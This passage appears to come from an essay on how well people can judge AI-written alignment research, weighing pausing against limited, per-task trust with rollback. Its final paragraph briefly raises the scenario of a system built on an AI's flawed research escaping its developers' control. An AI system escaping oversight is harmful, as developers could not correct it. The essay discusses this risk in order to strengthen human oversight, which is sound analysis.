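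*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* raised the same worry in 2026, and evidence from people who have tried to judge AI work supports it. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers after researching them. People quickly found errors in some of OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, but an expert could not understand one of them, although he knew the problem well. Mathematics is a favourable case because mathematicians agree on what a proof is and can sometimes have a computer check one. Alignment research often has neither advantage, especially when it makes claims about systems that nobody has built. None of these examples involved alignment research written by AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how well people would judge it.

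The critics conclude that if people can't judge such work, they should not rely on it to build more capable systems. This is the most cautious position, but people also struggle to judge alignment research by other people, and stopping alone would not make them better at it. Stopping would help if they used the time to find tests they lack today or to learn enough to check the arguments, but it would help much less if other developers carried on in the meantime.

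Some critics also doubt that companies would carry out their plans. Companies now assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable, and may assign their AI researchers in the same way. Defenders answer that even a small, fixed share of a rapidly growing AI workforce might be enough for safety research to keep up. That depends on whether safety or capabilities research is harder to speed up, which nobody yet knows.

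### Keeping trust small

A more modest policy is to decide separately for each task how far to trust an AI. People would trust it only as much as the task requires, write down exactly what they were assuming, and keep the ability to change their minds. Hardwig allows for something like this when he says he can choose where to establish his intellectual autonomy. The reviewer's company can likewise choose what it insists on checking, even if she can't check everything.

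The company could let her apply the exception only to internal tools that no outsider can reach, and send everything else to a specialist. It could also record each change she approves under the exception. If a specialist later found that the library's settings matter, the company could find and remove all those changes within hours. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues proposed in 2026 would suit this policy, because developers who can explain their system without an AI's help are better able to notice when they should withdraw their trust.

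Small amounts of trust can still add up to a large risk. Suppose a program depends on 200 assumptions, each with a 99.5% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all are true is only about 37%. Someone who judges each piece separately can also miss problems that arise when several pieces work together. The reviewer's flaw is one of these problems, since each component may be harmless on its own.

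People can't always undo the harm caused by misplaced trust. A company can quickly remove faulty code, but it can't recover customer records that an attacker has already copied. If developers used an AI's flawed research to build a system that escaped their control, they would have no chance to correct the mistake. Writing down the assumptions behind such a decision would show what people were relying on, but they would still have to judge in advance whether the evidence was good enough.
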